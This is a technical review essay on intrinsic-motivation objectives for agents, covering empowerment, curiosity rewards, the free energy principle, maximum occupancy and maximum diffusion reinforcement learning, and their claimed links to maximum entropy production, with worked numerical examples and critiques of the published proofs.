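All of this assumes the agent can predict what its actions do. An agent on a grid with four reliable moves has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is. If it could be anywhere on an infinite grid, it can't predict its final position from its move, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. A poor model causes a similar problem, because a place the agent hasn't learned about looks as unpredictable as one that is truly random. Empowerment doesn't reward the agent for learning about such places, so an agent that tries to increase its estimated empowerment may avoid them even where it would have had plenty of control.

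The original definition also fixes each imagined sequence of actions in advance, so the agent can't react to what happens. Suppose a gust of wind blows an agent into one of two lanes at random, after which it can stay or switch. If it has to decide before the gust, its final lane is random whatever it chooses, and its empowerment is zero. If it can see where it landed before deciding, it can choose its final lane, and its empowerment is 1 bit. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) define a version that allows such reactions. It matches the original in deterministic worlds, but better describes an agent's control where noise could cause something irreversible, such as a fall from a windy bridge.

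### Does empowerment prepare an agent for other goals?

Salge and colleagues propose an "AI empowerment hypothesis", that seeking empowerment helps an artificial agent with a range of later goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version for an agent that learns a set of skills in a world with finitely many states, and then receives a reward function drawn at random, with no state favoured over another. The average reward from the agent's best skill has a lower bound that rises with the information its skills convey about its future state. Ji and colleagues also show that empowered states are central, meaning that they give access to very different distributions of future states. In one of their grids, where a key opens extra areas, an agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room.

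A lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more empowered of two states is the better one to start from. Suppose one state gives reliable access to two outcomes, for an empowerment of 1 bit. Another gives access to three, but the agent gets the one it aims for only 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, for an empowerment of 0.66 bits. If the reward for each outcome comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the agent can expect a reward of 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second. The third option raises the expected reward by more than the unreliability lowers it, yet empowerment ranks the first state higher.

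Ji and colleagues identify two larger gaps. In a continuous world, an agent may have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all lead to almost the same place, so a smooth reward function gives them nearly the same reward. If the rewards depend mainly on things the agent can't control, even very high empowerment may be almost useless. The hypothesis therefore holds only under assumptions about which goals are likely to come up.

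### The biological case

Klyubin and colleagues begin their biological argument with the problem that natural selection gives an organism very little guidance during its life, since an organism can't learn from a mistake that kills it. They suggest that organisms would benefit from a local signal of how well placed they are that works in many situations. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a person's bank account all seem to serve this purpose, and each increases what the organism can do.

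Salge and colleagues turn this idea into two biological hypotheses. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. Salge and colleagues do not claim that organisms calculate channel capacities, and the hypothesis doesn't require it. The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation increases the empowerment of organisms. Sensors that detect nothing an animal can influence, and actions whose effects it can't sense, use resources but bring little benefit. A fish population in permanent darkness, for example, should eventually lose its eyes.

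Some of the evidence comes from simulated evolution. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre and evolved its sensor to maximise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sampling point. Near the source, the evolved sensors captured the agent's position relative to it, but farther away they captured only its direction. When the researchers evolved the actions instead, many different sets of actions did equally well.

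The sensors suited their surroundings, as the evolutionary hypothesis predicts. But these experiments used empowerment as the measure of fitness, so they can't show that ordinary natural selection increases it. Salge and colleagues propose a better test, which is to evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

The evidence from people is suggestive but indirect. Salge, Glackin and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and may suffer if they can't escape them. They also cite research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. Both findings fit the behavioural hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler idea that people dislike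 failing at a task, since someone with little control will usually fail more often. A better test would give people no task and let them choose between situations that differ in empowerment but are equally pleasant, safe and novel.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that no work so far is conclusive for any of their hypotheses, and that the general statements may be too broad to test until someone applies them to a particular case.

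## Curiosity and the free energy principle

An agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to investigate a place it can't yet predict. Curiosity objectives provide one by basing an agent's reward on its prediction errors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the oldest versions in two 1991 papers.

### Three rewards for learning

Each objective starts with a model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its present state and its action. In the simplest version, the reward is the prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as

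r = e(s, a | θₜ),

where s is the state, a is the action, θₜ is the model at time t, and e measures how far the prediction was from what happened.

Learning progress is the drop in error after the model trains on the outcome:

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁).

Both errors are for the same outcome, measured before and after one training step. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses the term more loosely, to mean an abstract target that this formula and others only approximate.

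Information gain requires an agent that holds a probability distribution over possible models and updates it when data D arrive. The reward is the distance its beliefs move:

IG = KL(p(θ|D) ‖ p(θ)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. Information gain, averaged over the outcomes the agent expects, equals the mutual information between the next observation and the model's unknown parameters. Empowerment is also a mutual information, but between observations and the agent's actions.

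### A television that shows coin flips

Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair coin flip every second. The agent doesn't know the coin is fair and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. The table shows the reward for the next flip if heads and tails have come up equally often so far.

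| Flips already seen | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.42 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.11 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.014 bits | 0.007 bits |

If the first flip lands heads, the agent's probability density for the chance of heads, h, changes from 1 everywhere to 2h. The information gain is the divergence between the two densities, which is ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats (0.28 bits).

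Nobody can forecast a fair coin with an average error below 1 bit. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore receives 1 bit per flip for as long as it watches, and nothing in a corridor it has learned to predict. In the noisy-television problem, such an agent keeps watching a screen that shows random outcomes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.

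Information gain avoids the trap because the agent learns less about the coin from each flip than from the one before. Learning progress avoids it only if the model converges. Suppose a model always moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward the latest result. After a head, its forecast probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and its error on that flip falls from 1 bit to 0.86. The agent receives a reward of 0.14 bits although the next flip is just as unpredictable, and it will keep receiving some reward on every flip.

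Bhaskara and Wang address this by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that would remain after unlimited training. The reward is the current error minus this estimate, so the reward for the coin is 1 − 1 = 0. They show that Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases. Setting the estimate to zero gives prediction error, and basing it on the error after a single training step gives learning progress. In a small grid world with both learnable and random regions, their agent built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen places.

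### From robots to language models

Most deep-learning versions changed how the agent measures error. In 2017, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module compared predictions with outcomes in a space of learned features instead of raw pixels. Random Network Distillation rewarded the agent's error in predicting the output of a fixed, random network. This error tends to be large for unfamiliar images. Other methods rewarded disagreement among several models or estimated information gain directly, as VIME did in 2016.

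Researchers were still working on the television problem in 2025 and 2026. Hou and colleagues reward an agent with the difference between the error expected from the previous model and the error of the current one. They prove that under certain assumptions, including Gaussian noise, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They also describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but their theorem gives only a lower bound, so a larger reward need not mean the agent learned more.

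Developers of large language models now use the word "curiosity" for something else. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train a model on mathematics problems and add a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | o₍<t₎, q).

Here q is the question, T is the length of the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text. The method caps the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that the model does not trade accuracy for novelty, and adds another bonus for disagreement among estimates of the expected reward. It raised scores on a hard mathematics competition by about 3 points. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also calculates a curiosity reward from the probabilities the model gives to its own text.

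*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) objects that such rewards measure how varied a model's output is, not how well the model predicts the world. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the objection is correct by the 1991 definitions, since there is nothing outside the model for it to predict. The paper cites other systems that come closer to those definitions. WorldLLM revises written hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions that test them. Plain prediction error worked better there than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery compares a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards large changes.

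The formulas for these rewards use predictions, observations and probabilities, and contain no physical quantities such as heat, temperature or entropy production. For example, an agent that watches the coin gains 0.28 bits from the first flip whether the screen uses 5 watts or 500.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

The physical claim enters through the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed. It concerns systems that persist, such as cells and animals, and the "surprise" of what they sense, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. An animal usually can't calculate this surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It could instead work with variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise. In slightly simplified notation, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of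 the free energy principle?*, give it as

F = −log p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)),

where o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world, q is the animal's belief about that state, and p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

For example, a fish might live in water that is cold 20 per cent of the time and have a temperature sense that is right 90 per cent of the time. It senses cold 26 per cent of the time, so the surprise when it does is 1.94 bits. If the fish still puts the chance of cold water at 20 per cent, its free energy is 2.69 bits. In this framework, perception updates that belief to the 69 per cent given by Bayes' rule, which lowers free energy to 1.94 bits. No belief can lower it further, but the fish can change its observation through action, by swimming until it senses warmth, which has a surprise of only 0.43 bits.

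### Expected free energy

Active inference is the framework that turns this idea into a rule for choosing actions. An agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and favours plans with low scores. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, splits G into two terms, which amount to

G = −E[log P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))].

The first is a preference term. P(o) is high for observations the agent "prefers", such as a healthy body temperature, so a plan that leads to them scores low. In practice, P(o) works much like a reward that the designer has chosen. The second term, which accounts for curiosity, subtracts the expected information gain about the hidden state.

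Suppose an agent can watch the coin on the screen or face a blank wall. It treats the face of the coin at each flip as a hidden state, which the screen reveals. If it equally prefers seeing heads, tails and the wall, the preference term is 1.58 bits for both plans. Watching also provides 1 bit of information, so G is 0.58 for the screen and 1.58 for the wall, and the agent watches the screen. If its preferences are instead 80 per cent for the wall and 10 per cent for each face of the coin, G is 2.32 for the screen and 0.32 for the wall, so it faces the wall.

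With equal preferences, this agent has the noisy-television problem again. Every flip has a new hidden state, so the information gain stays at 1 bit. The gain would shrink only if the agent were learning about the coin's bias, which stays the same from flip to flip. Information gain therefore protects an agent from noise only if the designer chooses the right unknown for it to learn about.

The curiosity term also depends on how we extend free energy into the future. If we average the ordinary free energy of future observations and let the agent update its beliefs after each one, the information-gain term cancels. This leaves only the preference term, so an agent with equal preferences has no reason to choose the screen over the wall. Curiosity appears because G uses the belief the agent holds *before* it observes anything. Kiefer defends this choice because G expresses a prior belief about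 which plans the agent will follow. That may be a good reason, but it concerns planning, so a proof that physical systems minimise variational free energy would not by itself show that they are curious.

### What the name borrows from thermodynamics

In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy of a body is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Variational free energy has a similar form:

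F = E_q[−log p(s, o)] − H(q).

The "energy" is an average negative log probability, the entropy is the Shannon entropy of a belief, and there is no temperature. For the fish with the correct belief, the "energy" is 2.83 bits and the entropy is 0.89 bits, and their difference is the 1.94 bits found above.

For a molecule in a heat bath, variational and thermodynamic free energy are the same apart from a constant and a change of units, because the Boltzmann distribution relates the probability of each state to its energy. No similar relation links a fish's beliefs about the water to physical energy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that the principle's free energy is "not a physical free energy".

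A chemical simulation shows how much variational free energy can differ from entropy production. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) studies a model in which spots of one substance grow, divide, compete for another substance and die. One reaction in the model cannot run backward, so its entropy production has no finite value. Pearson could still calculate a variational free energy for each spot, and it almost exactly equaled the surprise of the chemical flow across the spot's edge.

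### From steady states to inference

The principle's proponents also derive it from equations of motion, so its borrowed name doesn't settle whether it is physics. They consider a noisy system that has reached a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in any given state no longer changes. One part of the system's motion carries it toward more probable states, against the noise, and another part circulates without changing the probabilities. Improbable states are by definition surprising, so the first part reduces surprise.

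This claim is independent of maximum entropy production (MEP), so a refutation of MEP would not count against the free energy principle. In simple models with constant noise, doubling the circulation quadruples the entropy production but leaves every state's probability, and so its surprise, unchanged. The principle therefore doesn't favour fast dissipation over slow.

To argue from falling surprise to inference, proponents divide the system into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, made up of sensory and active states. The boundary must be a Markov blanket, which means that once its state is known, the internal states provide no further information about the external states. Friston argued in 2013 that the internal states of such a system will appear to hold correct Bayesian beliefs about the external states.

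Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that this argument fails at several steps. First, its proponents used two definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary, while the other requires that they be statistically independent once the boundary's present state is known. Biehl and colleagues constructed small linear systems that satisfy each definition without the other.

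The difference is clear in a system of three variables, where an inside variable and an outside variable both respond to the same boundary variable and don't affect each other. All three have equal noise and return to rest at the same rate. Knowing the boundary's present state removes only half of the covariance between inside and outside, because both also depend on its past states.

Even if both definitions hold, Biehl and colleagues show by counterexample that internal states need not encode any belief that makes the free energy equations true. Letting the belief depend on the boundary as well avoids this problem but makes the result trivial, because one can then define the belief to be the correct one. Where a suitable belief does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. The original proof rests on the inference that the error is at its minimum of zero because its slope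 is zero, but the slope can also be zero where the error is large.

Aguilera and colleagues examined how often the conditions hold in weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest case, and found that exact Markov blankets require special combinations of parameters. The derivation also requires that no circulation cross between the groups of states. This is possible only if the groups influence one another symmetrically, which living things and their surroundings rarely do.

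They also object to inferring a system's behaviour from its average motion. In the derivation, free energy governs the system's motion averaged over all the occasions when its boundary is in a given state. This average leaves out how the system reached that state. In one of their examples, a system spirals in toward its resting point while the average motion points away from it.

### Replies and the position in 2026

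Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, had already replied to Biehl and colleagues that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues direct their spiral example at this weaker claim. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about the motion of a system's most likely state, but think the critics misread how surprise and free energy relate at their minima.

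Sakthivadivel (2022) gives a more far-reaching reply in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*. He considers the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that it would regain its explanatory power if it concerned whole paths instead of states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports that this change has resolved several of the objections, because the path-based version requires no assumption about a steady state.

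The change does help with the three-variable system. Given the boundary's entire history, the inside and outside are statistically independent. But the same is true of any two things that interact only through a third and have separate sources of noise. Because this makes blankets easier to have, having one is weaker evidence that something is alive or makes inferences.

Pearson's simulation illustrates this trade-off. The dependence between the concentrations inside and just outside a spot was 0.075 nats. Holding the flow across the edge fixed raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so when it is fixed, a higher concentration on one side implies a higher one on the other. Holding the concentration at the edge fixed lowered the dependence only to 0.061. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay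 beyond it. However, an even thinner band did the same for patches with no spot, so this blanket is a property of diffusion and not of the spots. The test is limited because the theory assumes noise and the model has none, and because Pearson examined single instants, not histories.

The mathematics has improved since *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a thesis by a proponent, recalled a "physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations. But no one has shown that ordinary persisting systems have the kind of Markov blanket that would justify describing them as making inferences. Engineers continue to build on the older mathematics. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), for example, assumes a steady state and a Markov blanket.

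Biehl and colleagues state that their objections don't apply to approaches that assume from the start an agent that minimises expected free energy. A robot programmed with that rule will follow it, and its information-gain term will determine how curious it is, whether or not cells and fish follow the same rule.

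## Entropy over future paths in reinforcement learning

Wissner-Gross and Freer used the entropy of future paths to define a force. Other researchers use it as an objective in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Two recent methods do this without appealing to maximum entropy production (MEP). Both build on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for unpredictable action to the ordinary reward:

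V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ))].

Here V(s) is the value of starting in state s, r is the reward, H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so a γ close to 1 gives a long horizon. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives none. The best policy presses the rewarding button 73 per cent of the time if α = 1, and almost always if α = 0.1. Engineers normally use the bonus to keep an agent trying new things while it learns to collect reward.

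### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, remove the reward altogether. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to fill as much of the space of possible actions and states as it can. Its return for a path is

R = −Σ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)^α p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β],

where π is the probability that the agent takes the action and p is the probability that the action leads to the next state. Improbable actions and improbable results both raise the return. On average, each step contributes α times the entropy of the action plus β times the entropy of the next state once the action is known. With β = 0, this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero.

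The logarithm comes from a set of axioms about how much "occupancy" an agent gains from a step of probability p. The gain must depend only on p, decrease as p increases, and have a continuous slope. The occupancy of a two-step path must also equal the sum of the occupancies of its steps. This last axiom rules out most alternatives, such as 1 − p. With that gain, each of two fair coin flips would contribute ½, but the two-flip path, with probability ¼, would contribute ¾ instead of 1. With −ln p, each flip contributes ln 2 and the path contributes ln 4, which equals 2 ln 2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only −ln p, or a positive multiple of it, satisfies all the axioms.

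The proof justifies only equal weights, α = β, because p in the axioms is the joint probability of the action and its result. Unequal weights are a later generalisation. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, although the axioms give no reason to set β to zero. The value of β determines whether the agent seeks randomness in a noisy world, but has no effect in a deterministic one because the next state has no entropy once the action is known.

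To find the best policy, the agent solves a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp[(β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′))/α].

The outer sum runs over the available actions, and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to its term. Suppose α = β = 1, one action leads to either of two states with equal probability, another always leads to a third state, and all three states have the same future. The terms are then in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent takes the random action two thirds of the time.

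The equation also gives the agent a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has only one action and its future has no entropy. The strength of this reason depends on the actions available while it is alive. Suppose β = 0, γ = 0.99, and the agent has one safe action, which leaves it where it is, and one fatal action. It takes the fatal action about 3 per cent of the time, because it has no other way to vary its behaviour. With nine safe actions, that probability falls below 10^−90.

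### Rooms, food and a pet

The main experiment put agents in four connected rooms of 5 by 5 cells, each with food in one corner. An agent had up to nine moves, including staying still. It used one unit of energy per step and died when it ran out. The maximum occupancy agent roamed all four rooms when it had energy to spare and went almost directly to food when it was running low. A random walker starved before it had seen much of the arena. A third agent, rewarded mainly for survival, spent most of its time near one food source, even though it took a random action 45 per cent of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose that rate so that this agent would survive as long as the maximum occupancy agent.

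In a variant that resembles the noisy-television problem, every move in one room took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent spent more time in this room when β was larger and less when γ was larger. An agent with a long horizon has a reason to leave, because it cannot reliably reach food from a room where its actions have no predictable effect.

In another experiment, the agent had a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened or closed a fence across the pet's path. The agent left the fence open nearly all the time with α = β = 1, and about half the time with β = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the first result a basic form of altruism, but the agent values the pet only as a source of randomness and would value a dice-throwing machine in the same way.

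### Comparison with empowerment and active inference

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also report that agents based on empowerment or expected free energy behave much more predictably than the maximum occupancy agent. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment alternated between the middle of a room and the food. In the task with a pole on a cart, the empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the maximum occupancy agent let it swing widely within the 36 degrees allowed on each side.

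The best policy for the free-energy agent provably takes the same action every time it is in a given state, unless several actions tie for the lowest score. This is because the expected free energy of a policy is an average of its actions' scores, weighted by how often the policy takes them, and an average is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest score. In the four rooms, even a tiny preference for the food cell broke the ties, and the agent settled there.

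The result of this proof depends as much on how the agent chooses actions as on free energy. An ordinary reward also has a deterministic best policy in a known world, and an empowerment agent takes the highest-scoring action by definition. Active inference agents can instead choose at random, giving better actions a higher probability.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) makes that fairer comparison. The agents lived on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active inference agents had different amounts of randomness, and one closely matched the maximum occupancy agent in action entropy and lifespan. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the matched active inference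 agent 3.8 times. With less randomness, active inference agents lived longer but explored less, and the entropy of their positions fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7. An even spread over the 25 cells would give 3.2.

Noise in the choice of action therefore does not fully explain the difference, but the set-up probably enlarges it. The only unknown was whether the food was there, so the information-gain term drew active inference agents to the food cells. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such agents to explore broadly where uncertainty is more widespread. They also tested an empowerment agent, which stayed near one food source, but it looked only five moves ahead and the sources were eight moves apart. Moreno-Bote also co-developed the original principle, so the comparison is not independent.

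### When an action is listed twice

The maximum occupancy principle has no task reward, but its results depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, each of which always leads to a different outcome, and looks one step ahead with α = 1 and β = 0. The Bellman equation gives a value of ln(1 + 1) = ln 2. If someone adds a third button that does the same thing as the first, the value rises to ln 3, even though the agent can do nothing new.

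| | Two different buttons | The same buttons plus a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy value | ln 2 | ln 3 |
| Empowerment | ln 2 | ln 2 |

Empowerment doesn't change, because an action that duplicates another's outcome adds nothing to it. The maximum occupancy agent now produces the copied outcome two thirds of the time instead of half. If it had to choose one of these sets of buttons to use forever, with γ = 0.99, it would almost certainly choose the set with the copy.

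One remedy is to merge actions that have identical effects, but an action with an almost identical effect would still count as completely new, whereas it would add very little to empowerment. A supporter could reply that the principle is meant to value variety of movement for its own sake. That aim is coherent, but somebody then has to decide which movements count as different.

The four-room experiment includes such a decision. Its agent cannot choose to walk into a wall, so it has nine actions in open space and four in a corner. A modeller could equally count a push against the wall as an action that leaves the agent in place, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did for the empowerment agent. Every cell would then offer nine actions, and the agent would lose one reason to avoid corners. They report that fixing the number of actions changes the agent's behaviour.

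They also consider replacing the action entropy with a relative entropy, which compares the policy with a uniform choice among the available actions. The reward becomes H(A|s) − ln n, where n is the number of available actions. Adding a copy of an action no longer helps, because a uniform policy earns zero however many actions there are. But it also earns zero when the agent is dead, so this agent acts like a random walker and soon dies. The maximum occupancy agent therefore seeks survival because its reward can be higher when more actions are available, which is also why it benefits from copies.

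### Maximum diffusion

*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) starts from the problem that most learning methods assume each piece of data is independent of the last, but a robot's body moves continuously, so each sensor reading resembles the one before. Random actions don't necessarily solve this. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and then explore very little.

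They therefore ask which distribution over paths would be the least correlated for an agent that cannot jump. They find it with maximum caliber. If the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1, every state is equally likely at every moment and the agent would have to teleport. To prevent this, they add a continuity constraint, which fixes the average velocity fluctuations at each point x:

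⟨ẋẋᵀ⟩ₓ = C(x).

The matrix C(x) describes how far, and in which directions, the system tends to spread from x in a short time. Maximising the entropy under this constraint gives

P[x(t)] ∝ exp(−½ ∫ ẋᵀ C(x)⁻¹ ẋ dt).

This is simplest to see for one variable and short, separate time steps. The constraint then fixes the mean square length of a step, and the distribution with the most entropy for a given mean square is a bell curve centred on zero. Each step is a random draw from this curve, whose width depends only on where the system is now. The result is diffusion, like the motion of a pollen grain in water. As with the particle that hops or stays, earlier steps are irrelevant because no constraint links one step to another, so the calculation does not need to assume that they are.

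To include a task, Berrueta and colleagues multiply the probability of each path by the exponential of its reward, then train a policy whose paths come as close as possible to this target. The reward per step becomes

r̂ = r − α ln[p(x′|x, u) π(u|x)/p_max(x′|x)],

where u is the action, x′ is the next state and p_max is the probability of that step under pure diffusion. Without p_max, the bonus would be the maximum occupancy return with equal weights. With only the π term, it would be the bonus from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

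One of the paper's main theorems is not quite right. It states that the new objective reduces to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when the agent's transitions between states already match p_max. The proof moves an average over actions inside a logarithm, which discards the information that actions carry about the next state.

Suppose, for example, that there are two states and p_max gives each a probability of ½, the form the paper uses for agents that can jump. One button leads to the first state, another to the second, and a third to either at random. With no task reward, an agent trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning presses each button a third of the time. An agent trained with the maximum diffusion objective presses the random button half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The two policies differ even though both match p_max exactly. The reduction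 holds, apart from a constant, if p_max is uniform and all actions are equally noisy.

### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if an average over one long run equals an average over many separate runs. For example, a cleaning robot might wander through a house and always be able to get back to any room. If it spends a fifth of the year in the kitchen, then about a fifth of a large fleet of such robots, each in an identical house, will be in the kitchen at any moment. If the robots can fall down the cellar stairs and get stuck, one robot's history no longer represents the fleet.

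Berrueta and colleagues prove that maximally diffusive paths are ergodic in a bounded, connected space, provided the system can vary in every direction. They use this to prove that if some algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy for their objective, the long-run result will not depend on the starting conditions, and one continuous run will teach the agent as well as many restarts. They don't prove that a neural network can learn such a policy, or establish how long a run has to be.

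Ergodicity also doesn't make successive observations independent. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, with a 1 per cent chance of switching at each step. Its motion is ergodic, and over time it spends half its steps in each room. But 1,000 steps give only about as good an estimate of that fraction as 10 independent observations would. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a review by Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), says ergodic, diffusion-driven trajectories "reduce or eliminate temporal correlations in robot data". For a robot that moves continuously, "reduce" is the safer claim. Murphey is an author of both works.

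The review places maximum diffusion within ergodic control, in which a designer specifies how much time a robot should spend in each region (the target distribution) and an algorithm finds a path that matches. Sun and colleagues explain why coverage matters with a game in which a learner tests points to find a hidden rectangle. If the learner tests an n-by-n grid, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but testing within the grid never reveals any part of the rectangle outside it. They list where the target distribution should come from as an open challenge.

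### The point mass and the swimmer

In their experiments, Berrueta and colleagues added a bonus of (α/2) ln det C(x) to an existing planning method, NN-MPPI. They compared the result with plain NN-MPPI and soft actor-critic, both of which are maximum-entropy methods. Apart from a constant, ln det C(x)/2 is the entropy of one diffusive step. Kappen's objection to causal entropic forces does not carry over directly, because C(x) here depends on what the controller does and not only on outside noise.

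The simplest task was to move a point mass from a corner of a square to its centre. One setting controlled how easily the mass could move sideways, from 1 (as easily as in the other direction) to 0.001. All three methods succeeded at 1, but only maximum diffusion succeeded at 0.001. The differences had P-values below 0.001 at each of the four values tested. These P-values overstate the certainty because each method produced only ten trained policies per value, and the researchers tested each policy 100 times and treated the 1,000 results as independent.

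In the other main task, a simulated swimmer with three links and two powered joints had to swim as fast as possible. Its performance improved as α rose from 1 to 100 and got worse at 500 and 1,000. Berrueta and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of ergodicity. However, their theorem shows that diffusion is ergodic for any bounded reward in a bounded space, so it doesn't predict such a threshold. A simpler explanation is that the bonus for exploring had come to outweigh the reward for swimming.

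With α = 100 and a tail one-tenth as heavy as the other links, maximum diffusion performed almost identically in all ten training runs. NN-MPPI did well on average but varied from run to run, and soft actor-critic struggled even after a million steps. With a full-weight tail, only maximum diffusion learned to swim. It did even better with that tail after training on the light one, probably because the easier body let it gather more varied data.

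The theory predicts less benefit where an agent can get irreversibly stuck. Results from a simulated four-legged "ant" that could flip onto its back fit this prediction, since with restarts, maximum diffusion was no better than NN-MPPI (P = 0.83). But maximum diffusion still beat both alternatives on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that could also get stuck upside down. Ergodicity may explain some of the method's success, but the method can also help where the proof does not apply.

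### What the theorems can support

Maximum caliber is a rule for choosing a path distribution when C(x) is all that is known about the motion. A pollen grain follows this distribution because water molecules keep hitting it. Nothing similar happens to a robot, and Berrueta and colleagues state that agents "do not realize maximally diffusive trajectories spontaneously". Someone has to train a policy to produce them. The theorem therefore describes how an agent built to be maximally diffusive would move, and a robot that moves differently does not refute it.

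The maximum occupancy theorem is further from physics, since it concerns only how to measure occupancy once a modeller has chosen the states and actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also offer the principle as a theory of animal behaviour, which needs separate evidence. So far they support it with simulated agents whose behaviour looks playful and goal-directed to a human observer.

A more direct test would be to let animals choose between two enclosures that offer the same outcomes, one of which has extra levers that, like the copied button, duplicate existing ones. Maximum occupancy with β = 0 predicts that the animals will prefer the enclosure with duplicates, while empowerment predicts no preference.

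## Whether the objectives inherit the weakness of maximum entropy production

An experiment with animals and duplicate levers could count for or against maximum occupancy without anyone measuring heat. Even so, there is a general doubt about every objective that people have linked with thermodynamics, which takes the form of a short argument:

1. The objective follows from maximum entropy production (MEP).
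2. Nobody has proved MEP.
3. Therefore the objective is unsupported.

Nobody has proved MEP. Dewar's derivation fails far from equilibrium, and later ones have not won acceptance. But this makes the objectives unsound only if they have no other support. Enthusiasts, like critics, assume that the objectives rest on MEP. They argue that MEP is a law of nature, and that an agent which keeps its options open is therefore only doing what matter does anyway. So the dispute is mostly about whether the objectives follow from MEP at all.

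### Three ways to depend on a principle

An objective's definition would depend on MEP if the formula contained entropy production or made sense only where MEP held. The reason for adopting the objective would depend on MEP if designers chose it because they thought physics favoured it. The claim that the objective is universal, meaning that organisms or matter in general pursue it unprompted, could also depend on MEP. The table shows what I think would follow if an experiment refuted every version of the principle.

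| Objective | Would the definition change? | Would designers lose a reason to adopt it? | Would a claim of universality lose support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropic forces | No | Yes, one of several | Yes |
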